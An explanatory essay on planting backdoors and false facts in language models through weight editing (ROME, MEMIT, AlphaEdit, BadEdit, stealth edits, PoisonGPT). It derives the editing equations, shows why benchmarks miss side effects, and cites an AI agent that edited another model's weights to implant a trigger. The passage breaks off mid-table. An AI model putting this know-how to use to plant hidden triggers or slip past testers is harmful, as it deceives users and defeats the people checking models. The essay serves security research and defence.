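# Backdoors Inserted into Large Language Models by Model Editing, and What They Cost the Model

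## Backdoors, model editing and the question of cost

A backdoor in a large language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word, phrase or topic, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model answers much as it did before, so a user who never types the trigger has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

A model that labels film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" can be altered so that it answers "Negative" whenever a certain rare word appears in the text, however warm the praise. It still sorts ordinary reviews as well as before. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) planted this behaviour in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does), using fifteen examples and two minutes of computing. They calculated a change to one matrix in each of a few layers and added it, rather than training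 the model in the ordinary sense.

Model editing directly alters a small set of weights to change one behaviour. Researchers devised it to correct facts, but several groups have since used it to insert backdoors, and they usually report that the model's other abilities hardly change. This is a security problem, and it also bears on the more theoretical question of how much a network must lose to hold a rule of behaviour that it does not normally show.

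### The MLP layer as a memory

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

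$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, which is how a pronoun can pick up traces of a noun two sentences back. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, and also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

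Inside the MLP layer are two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix spreads the incoming vector $x$ over a wider one, typically four times as wide according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The function $\sigma$ then silences many of the entries, and the second matrix brings the result back to the original width:

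$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

These two matrices hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, but for some years few people studied what they do. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and that the matching row of the second matrix is a value that makes certain next words more likely. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded.

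To test this, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and drew 160 of its 65,536 keys at random. For each key, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most and asked graduate students what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring word matched the word that followed the passage that most activated its key only about 3.5% of the time, though this is far above chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it, so these layers do not store one fact per row.

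Model editing rests on a looser version of the idea. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix alone as the memory. Their key is the whole vector $k$ that enters this matrix, with all its entries together, and their value is the vector $v = Wk$ that comes out, so no single neuron has to stand for anything. One matrix can hold a great many such pairs approximately, and a least-squares calculation gives a change that makes it return a new value for one key while disturbing the others as little as possible. In their example the key belongs to "Space Needle" and the old value leads to "Seattle"; after the edit the same key returns a value that leads to "Paris". They call the method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, because two vectors suffice to build the whole change. The editing literature mostly uses "key" and "value" in this sense. (Li and colleagues print the names of the two matrices the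 other way round, but they edit the same one.)

For a backdoor, the key has to represent the trigger and the value has to lead to the planted answer. Li and colleagues point out that a trigger can appear in a sentence about anything and that its vector changes with the surrounding words, so one key will not cover every case. They therefore store several key-value pairs for a single backdoor.

### From correcting facts to planting triggers

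Facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to fix a few of them is expensive. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, tends to overfit those examples and erase other things the model has learned. In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort the alternatives into three families: methods that keep corrections in a separate memory, methods that train a helper network to predict the weight change, and locate-and-edit methods, which identify the layers thought to hold an association and compute a change to their weights. ROME and BadEdit are both locate-and-edit methods.

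A good factual edit changes the answer to one question, however phrased, and leaves everything else alone. Similarly, a backdoor is meant to change the model's response to any input containing the trigger and leave everything else alone. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) note this similarity in *MEGen*, and Meng and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias.

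Youssef and colleagues write that model editing appeals to attackers because the code is free and the method needs very few examples, runs quickly, has precise effects and does little visible damage. Published results support at least the claims about effort. Qiu and colleagues needed fewer than 30 samples and 500 seconds to insert a backdoor into a chat model with 7 billion weights. The most recent attack also needed no human expert. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an inexpensive language model a backdoor rule in plain English, some labelled reviews and tools for inspecting another model's weights, but no formula and no hint about which layer to change. It worked out the edits itself over 18 sessions, averaging 16.5 minutes and $1.74 each. The planted behaviour then appeared on 99.2% of the triggered test reviews.

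The older method is to train the model on poisoned data, which pairs the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer until the model learns the link. When Li and colleagues did this to GPT-2 XL with 67,349 training examples, it took 7,780 seconds and updated all 1.5 billion weights. The backdoor worked, but the model's exact-match score on CoQA, an unrelated question-answering test, fell from 44.5 to 31.6. After their edit, the score was 44.3. Some of that gap probably comes from fine-tuning on one narrow task and has little to do with the backdoor itself. Poisoning also doesn't always take much data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly constant as model and corpus grew. The two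 methods differ more clearly in the access they require. A data poisoner has to get documents into someone else's training set, and the developer then pays for the computing. An attacker who edits the model needs a copy of the finished weights and then needs somebody to download the altered version.

### Measuring a backdoor

Three measures recur throughout this literature. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Clean performance is the edited model's score on untriggered inputs. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses this term instead of "clean accuracy" because accuracy only makes sense for classification. The false-trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

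Suppose a tester runs the review classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, before and after an edit, and counts how often it answers "Negative". The numbers are invented.

| Reviews | "Negative" before the edit | "Negative" after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positive, no trigger | 8 | 11 |
| 100 negative, no trigger | 90 | 92 |
| 100 positive, with trigger | 10 | 98 |

The attack success rate is 98%. The tester leaves negative reviews out of this count, since "Negative" is the right answer for them with or without a backdoor. Clean accuracy falls from 91% (92 positive and 90 negative reviews right, out of 200) to 90.5%. The false-trigger rate, also measured on positive reviews, is 11%.

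Each of these figures should be compared with its value before the edit. The unedited model already labeled 10 of the triggered positive reviews "Negative", so the edit accounts for 88 of the 98 points. The unedited model also made 8 of the 11 mistakes counted as false triggers. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed reporting this difference routinely, after finding that some backdoors triggered by style or syntax owed most of their apparent success to something other than the backdoor.

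An edit can also introduce errors that barely change clean accuracy. In the table, accuracy drops by half a point, which looks like noise, but only because two opposite changes nearly cancel: the edited model mislabels three more positive reviews as negative and gets two more negative reviews right. Liu and colleagues found the same cancellation in real edits. They also tested strings that resemble the trigger, such as the same symbol doubled or followed by a full stop. Their editing model's first attempts flipped 67% to 90% of triggered reviews, but also raised errors on the worst of these look-alikes by 25 to 55 percentage points. Revision reduced that increase to about 4 points. Measuring the false-trigger rate only on ordinary text would have missed most of these errors.

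### Four kinds of cost

Authors who call an edited backdoor cheap may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Making the edit takes the editor examples, computing time, money and skill. Figures such as two minutes or 1.74 dollars measure this effort, but they omit some of the preparation. ROME needs statistics about the model's keys, gathered beforehand from a sample of Wikipedia text, and somebody had to derive its formula. Liu and colleagues' editing model worked without either, though on target models of at most about 3 billion weights. Low effort matters a great deal for security, but we can infer little from it about the edit's lasting effects on the model.

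The number of weights changed is a poor guide to how much the model has had to store, and it can mislead in either direction. BadEdit altered about 2% of GPT-2 XL. One of Liu and colleagues' sessions changed the 6,144 weights of a single neuron, or 0.0005% of the model's 1.24 billion. Another session altered 22.47 million of the 22.54 million entries in one matrix. That is thousands of times as many weights, but it was a rank-one edit, so two vectors determine all of the changes, and it shifted the matrix by only 0.54% of its overall size.

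Extra computation per answer is the simplest of the four, because for a locate-and-edit method there is none. The edited matrix has the same shape as the old one, and the model performs the same multiplications whether the trigger is present or not. Youssef and colleagues note that response time therefore gives the user no clue. (A backdoor that makes the model write a longer answer does cost the extra tokens, but only when it fires.)

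An edit can also damage the model's performance on unrelated tasks. The number of weights changed does not determine how large this damage is. Li and colleagues also tried a poisoned-training method that updates only some layers of GPT-2 XL. It changed about three times as many weights as their edit, but it lowered the CoQA score by 6.6 points, to 37.9, while the edit lowered it by only 0.2. Edits can sometimes do serious damage too. Youssef and colleagues cite work in which some single ROME edits made the model collapse, and in which long runs of edits eventually left it unusable. They respond that later versions of the methods fixed much of this. I would give more weight to how widely anyone tested for damage than to either the failures or the fixes, because a near-zero loss on two or three benchmarks does not show that the model's other abilities are intact.

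### The question

According to some arguments about scheming AI, meaning AI that hides its aims from the people who train it, a hidden aim is a substantial burden on a model. The model would have to use some capacity or reasoning to keep track of when to act on the aim, and training would tend to remove anything whose benefits did not justify the resources it used. What follows for those arguments if a model can have a hidden behaviour with no extra computation and almost no loss of ability?

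A backdoor's cost to the model depends largely on what the edit has to add. GPT-2 XL could already answer "Negative", so the edit only had to link the trigger to that answer. Liu and colleagues' records show that in 16 of the 17 sessions that spread the change over a whole matrix, the editing model pointed it along the direction that already separated "Negative" from "Positive" in the target's output. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for backdoors planted during pre-training that make a model switch to another language. It compares the ten attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in setting the output language. The overlap it reports works out at three to six shared heads, and it concludes that the trigger uses existing circuits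 rather than forming a new one. This evidence suggests that a backdoor costs the model little when it only switches between things the model can already do. An aim that needed planning of its own could cost far more, but none of these experiments planted one.

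## What the editing equations protect and what they leave exposed

No locate-and-edit method can change a matrix's output for the trigger's key without also changing its output for some other keys, because the matrix is linear and the keys of ordinary text collectively point in practically every direction. The editor can only choose which other keys the edit affects most. ROME's formula confines most of the side effects to keys that ordinary text rarely produces, which helps explain why benchmark scores barely move after an edit and why benchmarks can miss damage.

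### One new pair, held exactly

Let $W$ be the matrix, $k_*$ the key to edit and $v_*$ the value it should return from now on. The matrix currently returns $Wk_*$, so the edit has to supply the difference, $r = v_* - Wk_*$. Now stack all the keys the matrix already serves as the columns of a large matrix $K$. Adding a change $\Delta$ to $W$ disturbs the outputs for those keys by $\Delta K$, and ROME looks for the change that makes this disturbance smallest:

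$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k_* = r$$

Meng and colleagues instead minimise the error on the stored values, assuming that pre-training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit to them. Under that assumption, the old error and the new disturbance add, so both versions of the problem have the same solution.

Write $C = KK^\top$. The squared disturbance is then the trace of $\Delta C \Delta^\top$. Attaching a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ to the constraint (with a factor of one half on the squared term) and setting the derivative to zero gives

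$$\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \Lambda k_*^\top C^{-1}$$

The constraint fixes $\Lambda$, because $\Delta k_* = \Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*)$ must equal $r$. The edited matrix is therefore

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{r\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edit adds a multiple of the column $r$ to the output for each incoming key. The row $k_*^\top C^{-1}$ measures how closely that key resembles $k_*$, after discounting the directions in which ordinary keys are large. The denominator is a single number that scales the result so that the edit adds exactly $r$ for $k_*$ itself.

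All the protection comes from $C$, the uncentred covariance of the keys. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned from, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ by running Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting 100,000 keys from all kinds of tokens, not only names. The scale of $C$ does not matter, because any constant factor cancels between the numerator and denominator.

The key $k_*$ and value $v_*$ must be computed before the formula can insert them. Meng and colleagues compute $k_*$ by averaging the keys at the last token of the subject's name across a number of short random contexts. Without those contexts, their combined editing score on GPT-2 XL dropped from 89.2 to 86.1. To find $v_*$, they run a small gradient search for a vector that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the layer's output, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what the subject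 is.

### How much an ordinary key receives

Give the edited matrix some other key $k$, and it returns $Wk + \ell(k)\,r$, where

$$\ell(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every input receives the same planted vector $r$, scaled by that input's leakage factor $\ell$. The input receives all of $r$ when $\ell = 1$, none of it when $\ell = 0$, and a push in the opposite direction when $\ell$ is negative.

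Suppose keys have two entries, and ordinary text varies a lot along the first and little along the second, so that $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. Let the trigger's key be $k_* = (1, 1)$ and an ordinary key be $k = (10, 0.1)$. The numerator is $0.01 \times 1 \times 10 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ and the denominator is $0.01 + 1 = 1.01$, so the ordinary key receives about 0.20 of the planted change. If $C$ were the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the factor would be $10.1 / 2 = 5.05$, and the ordinary key would receive about five times the change meant for the trigger.

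In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) describe ROME using the second version, the rank-one formula without $C$, and conclude that the method has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. Meng and colleagues' derivation does contain one, which is approximate but cuts the leak in this example by a factor of about 25.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same factor and interprets it geometrically. Multiplying every key by $C^{-1/2}$ "whitens" the space, so that ordinary keys vary equally in all directions. The leakage factor is the inner product of the whitened edited key and the other whitened key, divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key. An edit therefore has no effect on another key only if the two are perpendicular after whitening. Hu and colleagues computed the factor between stored facts in several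 model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3. In every layer they examined, the values were concentrated near zero but had heavy tails, so most pairs of facts barely interfere but a few interfere strongly. The values were closer to zero in larger models.

The formula also shows why a rare trigger leaks less. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, which is $C$ divided by the number of keys. Averaging the squared leakage factor over that text gives

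$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(k)^2\right] = \frac{k_*^\top \Sigma^{-1}\, \Sigma\, \Sigma^{-1} k_*}{(k_*^\top \Sigma^{-1} k_*)^2} = \frac{1}{k_*^\top \Sigma^{-1} k_*}$$

The last denominator is large when $k_*$ has large components in directions that ordinary text hardly uses. The table compares three possible triggers, with $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ and the same ordinary key $(10, 0.1)$ as before.

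| Trigger's key | Leak onto $(10, 0.1)$ | Same, with the identity in place of $C$ | Root-mean-square leak over ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, 0.2)$, much like ordinary text | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.20 | 5.05 | 1.00 |
| $(1, 5)$, far from ordinary text | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A two-dimensional example exaggerates the leak. Averaged over ordinary keys, $k^\top \Sigma^{-1} k$ equals the number of entries in a key, 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. Even a trigger whose key has only this average value would have a root-mean-square leak of about 1/80. "Rare" here describes the key at the edited layer, and a word that is rare in print can still produce a key close to that of a common word.

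Individual leaks can also be large even when the average is low. If the trigger's key is $(1, 1)$, an unusual but harmless input with key $(1, 4)$ has a leakage factor of $4.01 / 1.01$, or nearly 4. The formula penalizes changes in this direction only lightly because the sampled text seldom goes there, so the edit strongly affects inputs that do. This may explain why Liu and colleagues found so many errors on strings resembling the trigger, though their editing model did not follow ROME's formula.

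Meng and colleagues' tests of factual edits show that an edit can affect nearby facts without measurably affecting distant ones. On the question-answering set zsRE, they checked each edit against a random unrelated fact, and GPT-2 XL's accuracy was 24.2% both before and after. They then built a harder set, CounterFact, with questions about the edited subject's neighbours. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbours are places such as the Louvre. The share of neighbours for which GPT-2 XL still preferred the true answer fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. The zsRE test could not detect these modest losses because it checked only unrelated facts.

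### When the keys in the formula do not match

The leakage factor also applies to the trigger, because the trigger's key changes with the surrounding words. Each version of the key receives its own fraction of $r$, and only the exact vector $k_*$ is guaranteed to receive all of it.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced rare cases in which a single edit ruined a model to an error in ROME's released code. In the derivation, the denominator uses only the subject's key averaged over contexts, but the code also used the key of the subject with nothing before it. The two keys are usually close. But GPT-2 XL and GPT-J give the first token of any input a very unusual key, so when the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, the two keys hardly overlapped. For GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in these cases, compared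 with 9.60 in normal cases.

Dividing by such a small number makes the whole weight change enormous. The bare subject still receives the intended change, because the mistaken denominator matches its key, but the leak to every other key is hugely magnified. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 69 to as much as 26,085. When the averaged key was used throughout, it never exceeded 71. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) independently found the discrepancy in *Rebuilding ROME* and also prevented the collapse by using one kind of key throughout.

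On those same troublesome subjects, the corrected edit worked in only 5.19% of cases in GPT-2 XL, because the test prompts still began with the bare subject and so produced a key far from the edited one. Adding random text before the subject raised the success rate to 100%. A tester who tries a trigger only at the start of a prompt could therefore miss a working backdoor in such a model.

### Many pairs and several layers

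ROME meets its constraint exactly, but it stores one pair at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a batch edit called MEMIT. It puts the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the differences still to be supplied in $R$, then minimises the squared error on old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as relaxing ROME's equality constraint into a least-squares term. The solution is

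$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[kk^\top\right]$$

where the editor chooses $\lambda$ to set how heavily the old keys count.

The new pairs no longer hold exactly. For a single new pair, the edit produces only the fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the intended change, where $q = k_*^\top C_0^{-1} k_*$. Setting $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ in the earlier example gives $q = 1.01$, so the trigger receives about 0.50 of $r$ and the ordinary key about 0.10. Their ratio is 0.20, the same as under ROME. Raising $\lambda$ weakens the edit everywhere but does not make it more selective.

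The gain comes from storing pairs jointly. The change for each new key takes the other new keys into account, and a batch can include several versions of one trigger's key. It can also include pairs meant to preserve certain outputs of the matrix; BadEdit adds a term for clean data for much the same purpose. Later attacks use the same algebra but replace a word's key with a vector for a whole topic.

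MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, since large changes to one matrix tend to do more harm than small changes to many. It first searches for a target vector for the last of the chosen layers, then edits the layers from lowest to highest. In GPT-J, which has six such layers, the first closes a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, the second closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. After each step, Meng and colleagues run the model again to recompute the keys, because a change in one layer alters the keys that reach the layers above. After they stored 10,000 zsRE facts in GPT-J this way, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. Inserting the same facts one by one with ROME achieved 21.0%.

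### Writing only where ordinary text is silent

In ROME and MEMIT, protection is a matter of degree. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to make it absolute. They collect a matrix $K_0$ of keys from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, and look for directions that none of these keys uses. Such directions form the null space of $K_0K_0^\top$, and its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span it. If $\hat{U}$ holds those eigenvectors as columns, the matrix $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$ removes everything else from a vector. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies

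$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the outputs for the sampled keys stay exactly as they were. The editor no longer needs a term that balances old knowledge against new, and the update becomes

$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P \left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that later ones do not overwrite them.

The proof is sound, but real models do not quite meet its condition. A hundred thousand keys with several thousand entries each will normally span the whole space, and Fang and colleagues note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. They therefore treat any eigenvalue below $10^{-2}$ as zero, which turns an exact guarantee into a close approximation. In the two-dimensional example, neither eigenvalue is zero, so a strict projection would permit no edit at all. If the editor treats the second direction as unused, $P$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(0,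 1)$ and replaces $C^{-1}$ in the leakage factor. The ordinary key $(10, 0.1)$ then receives 0.10 of the change, half as much as under ROME.

Editing also damaged some neighbouring facts. After 2,000 edits with the projection, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 preferred the true answer on 67.88% of neighbour questions, down from 89.48% before editing. With MEMIT the figure was 51.56%, so the projection helped considerably. The remaining loss could come from the eigenvalue threshold, from neighbours whose keys the sample missed, or from edited layers affecting one another, and the published scores don't show which. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the projection experiment and obtained almost the same result, 68.96%. They also found that protection weakened when the number of edits went well beyond the 3,000 originally tested. A backdoor needs far fewer pairs than that, so this limit matters more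 for people who correct facts in bulk.

### Beyond the edited matrix

Each of these guarantees concerns the output of one matrix, either averaged over a sample of text or restricted to it. When someone uses the model for computer code, or in a language poorly represented in the sample, their inputs produce keys that had little influence on $C$ or $P$. The formulas don't bound how much the edit changes the matrix's output for those keys, though it could leave that output unchanged by chance.

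The equations also don't describe what the rest of the network does with an edit. A leaked fraction of $r$ joins the running sum at its position, attention can copy it to later positions, and every subsequent layer applies non-linear functions to the result. A small leak may fade, or it may change the answer if the model was already close to giving a different one. MEMIT runs the model repeatedly because the algebra cannot predict the effect on even the next edited layer. The search for $v_*$ likewise finds a vector that works by trying it in the full model. The edited model's behaviour therefore has to be measured even when $\|\Delta K\|$ is small.

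### Choosing the layer

The "locate" in locate-and-edit originally meant causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues devised to find where a model recalls a fact. They run the model three times, first without noise. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model mostly loses the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector to its value from the first run. If the answer comes back, that vector must carry much of the relevant information.

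Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contributions, over ten neighbouring layers at a time, recovered an average of up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name. ROME edits worked best in about the same place, which they took as confirmation.

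Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this holds fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should succeed best where the trace is strongest. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

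That contrast arises partly because ROME works well at almost every layer. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the others for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, including effects on paraphrases and neighbours, and with GPT-2 XL. They then changed the task, for example to erasing or strengthening a fact, and tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

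Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact, so the two papers disagree more about how useful tracing is than about the model. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject matters. They tested only short English statements of fact, in models of up to 6 billion weights.

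An attacker therefore does not have to find where the model stores the relevant behaviour to insert a backdoor. A successful edit at a layer is also poor evidence that the model used that layer for the behaviour before the edit. A defender who traces a behaviour to certain layers has not ruled out an edit elsewhere.

### Edits that fire only above a threshold

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, object to linear edits such as ROME because the leakage factor is rarely exactly zero. Each edit therefore "pollutes the latent representation of every input", and they see no way to guarantee that it does no harm. Their own edits use the non-linear function between the two MLP matrices as a gate. Each one overwrites a single neuron, which consists of one row of the first matrix and the matching column of the second. The new row detects the vector of one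 chosen prompt. For other prompts, the row's output is negative and the non-linear function shrinks it to almost zero, so the new column adds almost nothing to the layer's output.

What remains is the chance that some other prompt sets off the detector. Sutton and colleagues bound it using a measure of how spread out the model's vectors are. For a distribution $D$ of vectors and a number $\delta$, they define its intrinsic dimension as

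$$n(D, \delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\left(\langle x - y,\, y\rangle \ge \delta\right)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two independent draws from $D$. The probability is the chance that a simple linear test fails to separate them, so vectors that are easier to tell apart have a higher dimension. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, $n(D, 0)$ is exactly $d$. In language models it is typically much lower than the number of entries in the vectors.

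Their first theorem fixes the trigger and draws test prompts at random. If $\theta$ is the detector's threshold, with larger values making it fire more readily, then

$$P(\text{a random prompt activates the detector}) \le 2^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + n(D,\, 2\theta(\theta-2))\right)}$$

The factor of one half comes from a geometric argument about pairs of prompts. Normalisation places the vectors on a sphere, and the detector fires within a small cap around the trigger. If a random prompt lands in the cap with probability $p$, two independent prompts both do so with probability $p^2$. Two points in the same cap are close enough to count as inseparable under the definition at the looser threshold $2\theta(\theta-2)$. So $p^2$ cannot exceed $2^{-(1+n)}$, and taking the square root gives the bound. If the intrinsic dimension $n$ is 19, the chance that a random prompt fires the detector is at most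 about one in a thousand, and if it is 39, about one in a million.

A second theorem instead fixes the test prompt and draws the trigger at random from a distribution that the attacker controls. The same bound holds, now with the dimension of that distribution. A defender with a fixed list of test prompts therefore has little chance of hitting the trigger if the dimension is high.

Both results depend on random sampling, so they do not cover a tester who searches deliberately near a suspected trigger. Applying them also requires estimating the dimension from a finite set of prompts. They bound only how often the detector fires, not the effect of overwriting a neuron, which removes whatever the neuron did before on every input. Sutton and colleagues chose the neuron with the smallest weights, yet in later layers of the models they tested, this removal caused most of the measured change in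 the text.

The experiments agree with the theory where it applies. They covered 1,000 single edits from each of two sets of factual prompts, in Llama 3, GPT-J and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt in the set activated the detector. Early layers had a lower intrinsic dimension, and the guarantees there were weaker.

A stealth edit can be this selective because it only has to respond to a single prompt, whereas a backdoor like BadEdit's has to respond to one word in any sentence. A detector for that word would have to fire over a much wider region, and the bound weakens as the threshold loosens.

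## Single edits that plant a false fact

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a company building a tool to certify where models come from, released an altered copy of GPT-J that named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they made the change with a single ROME edit. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, GPT-J's real developer. After they announced what they had done, Hugging Face disabled the page.

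Huynh and Hardouin ran both versions of the model on one benchmark, ToxiGen, to show that ordinary testing would miss the edit. Accuracy differed by 0.1%. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes ToxiGen as a set of more than 270,000 machine-generated statements, toxic and benign, about 13 minority groups. The benchmark does not cover space flight, so a model that could no longer answer any question about the Apollo programme might score just as well. Huynh and Hardouin also write that the model stays accurate on every prompt except the target, but their only other evidence is one correct answer to a different question. They also had a product to promote, and the case for certifying models is stronger if testing cannot catch an edit. The demonstration is weak evidence that the edit had no side effects, though none of this makes it false.

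Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues had already published better evidence on the same model and method in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023). They repeated the CounterFact test of neighbouring facts but put the edited statement in front of each question. Without that statement, a ROME edit lowered GPT-J's score by about 4 points, as in the original test. With it, the unedited model scored 63% and the edited model 33%. The unedited model also did worse with the statement than without it, perhaps because models tend to repeat words they have just seen. In one of their examples, a smaller model edited to place the Louvre in Rome also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" once the prompt had mentioned the Louvre. Huynh and Hardouin imagined their model as a history tutor, and a pupil would often mention the edited subject before moving on to something else.

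### Is a false fact a backdoor?

A false fact works much like a backdoor inside the edited matrix, with the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" as the trigger.

BadEdit's trigger can be added to any film review, and the model still classifies the same review correctly without it. PoisonGPT, by contrast, has no separate trigger. It is meant to give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about the first man on the moon, and anyone who knows the right answer can see the error. The attacker cannot limit the false answer to chosen users or occasions, and the model does not have to hold two answers to the same question.

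Edited models sometimes keep both the old and the new answer. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, edited facts in a Llama model with 7 billion weights. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer 99.9% of the time when they used the original prompt, 74.7% when they used an equivalent one and 16.9% when the user expressed doubt. They also had GPT-4 chat with MEMIT-edited versions of the model, approaching each false fact through related topics. In 38% of 50 conversations the edited model went back to the original answer, and in another 22% it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. The edit seems to suppress the old fact without erasing it. The answer depends on the conversation, but nobody chose which conversations would bring back the old one, so this is better described as an unreliable edit than as a backdoor.

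### Misinformation in five models

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tested planted falsehoods much more widely. Chen and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version with the same results at the AAAI conference. They used five chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3, two versions of Mistral, Alpaca and Vicuna. They compared ROME with fine-tuning of a single layer and with in-context editing, which puts the false statement in the prompt. In-context editing changes no weights, so an attacker cannot use it to doctor a model that others will download.

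Half of their 200 false statements contradict common knowledge, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". The other half, which they call long-tail misinformation, use rare terms from five sciences, as in "Osteoblasts impede myelination". After each edit, they asked the model a direct question, a reworded version, and a version that replaced the subject with an alias ("What do immunizations contain?"). GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the planted one, and the table gives the percentage that did. Before editing, no model exceeded 12% on any of the three types of question.

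| Method and model | Common, direct | Common, reworded | Common, alias | Long-tail, direct | Long-tail, reworded | Long-tail, alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 3 | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| ROME, Mistral v0.1 | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
| ROME, Mistral v0.2 | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 49 | 13 |
| ROME, Alpaca | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 38 | 6 |
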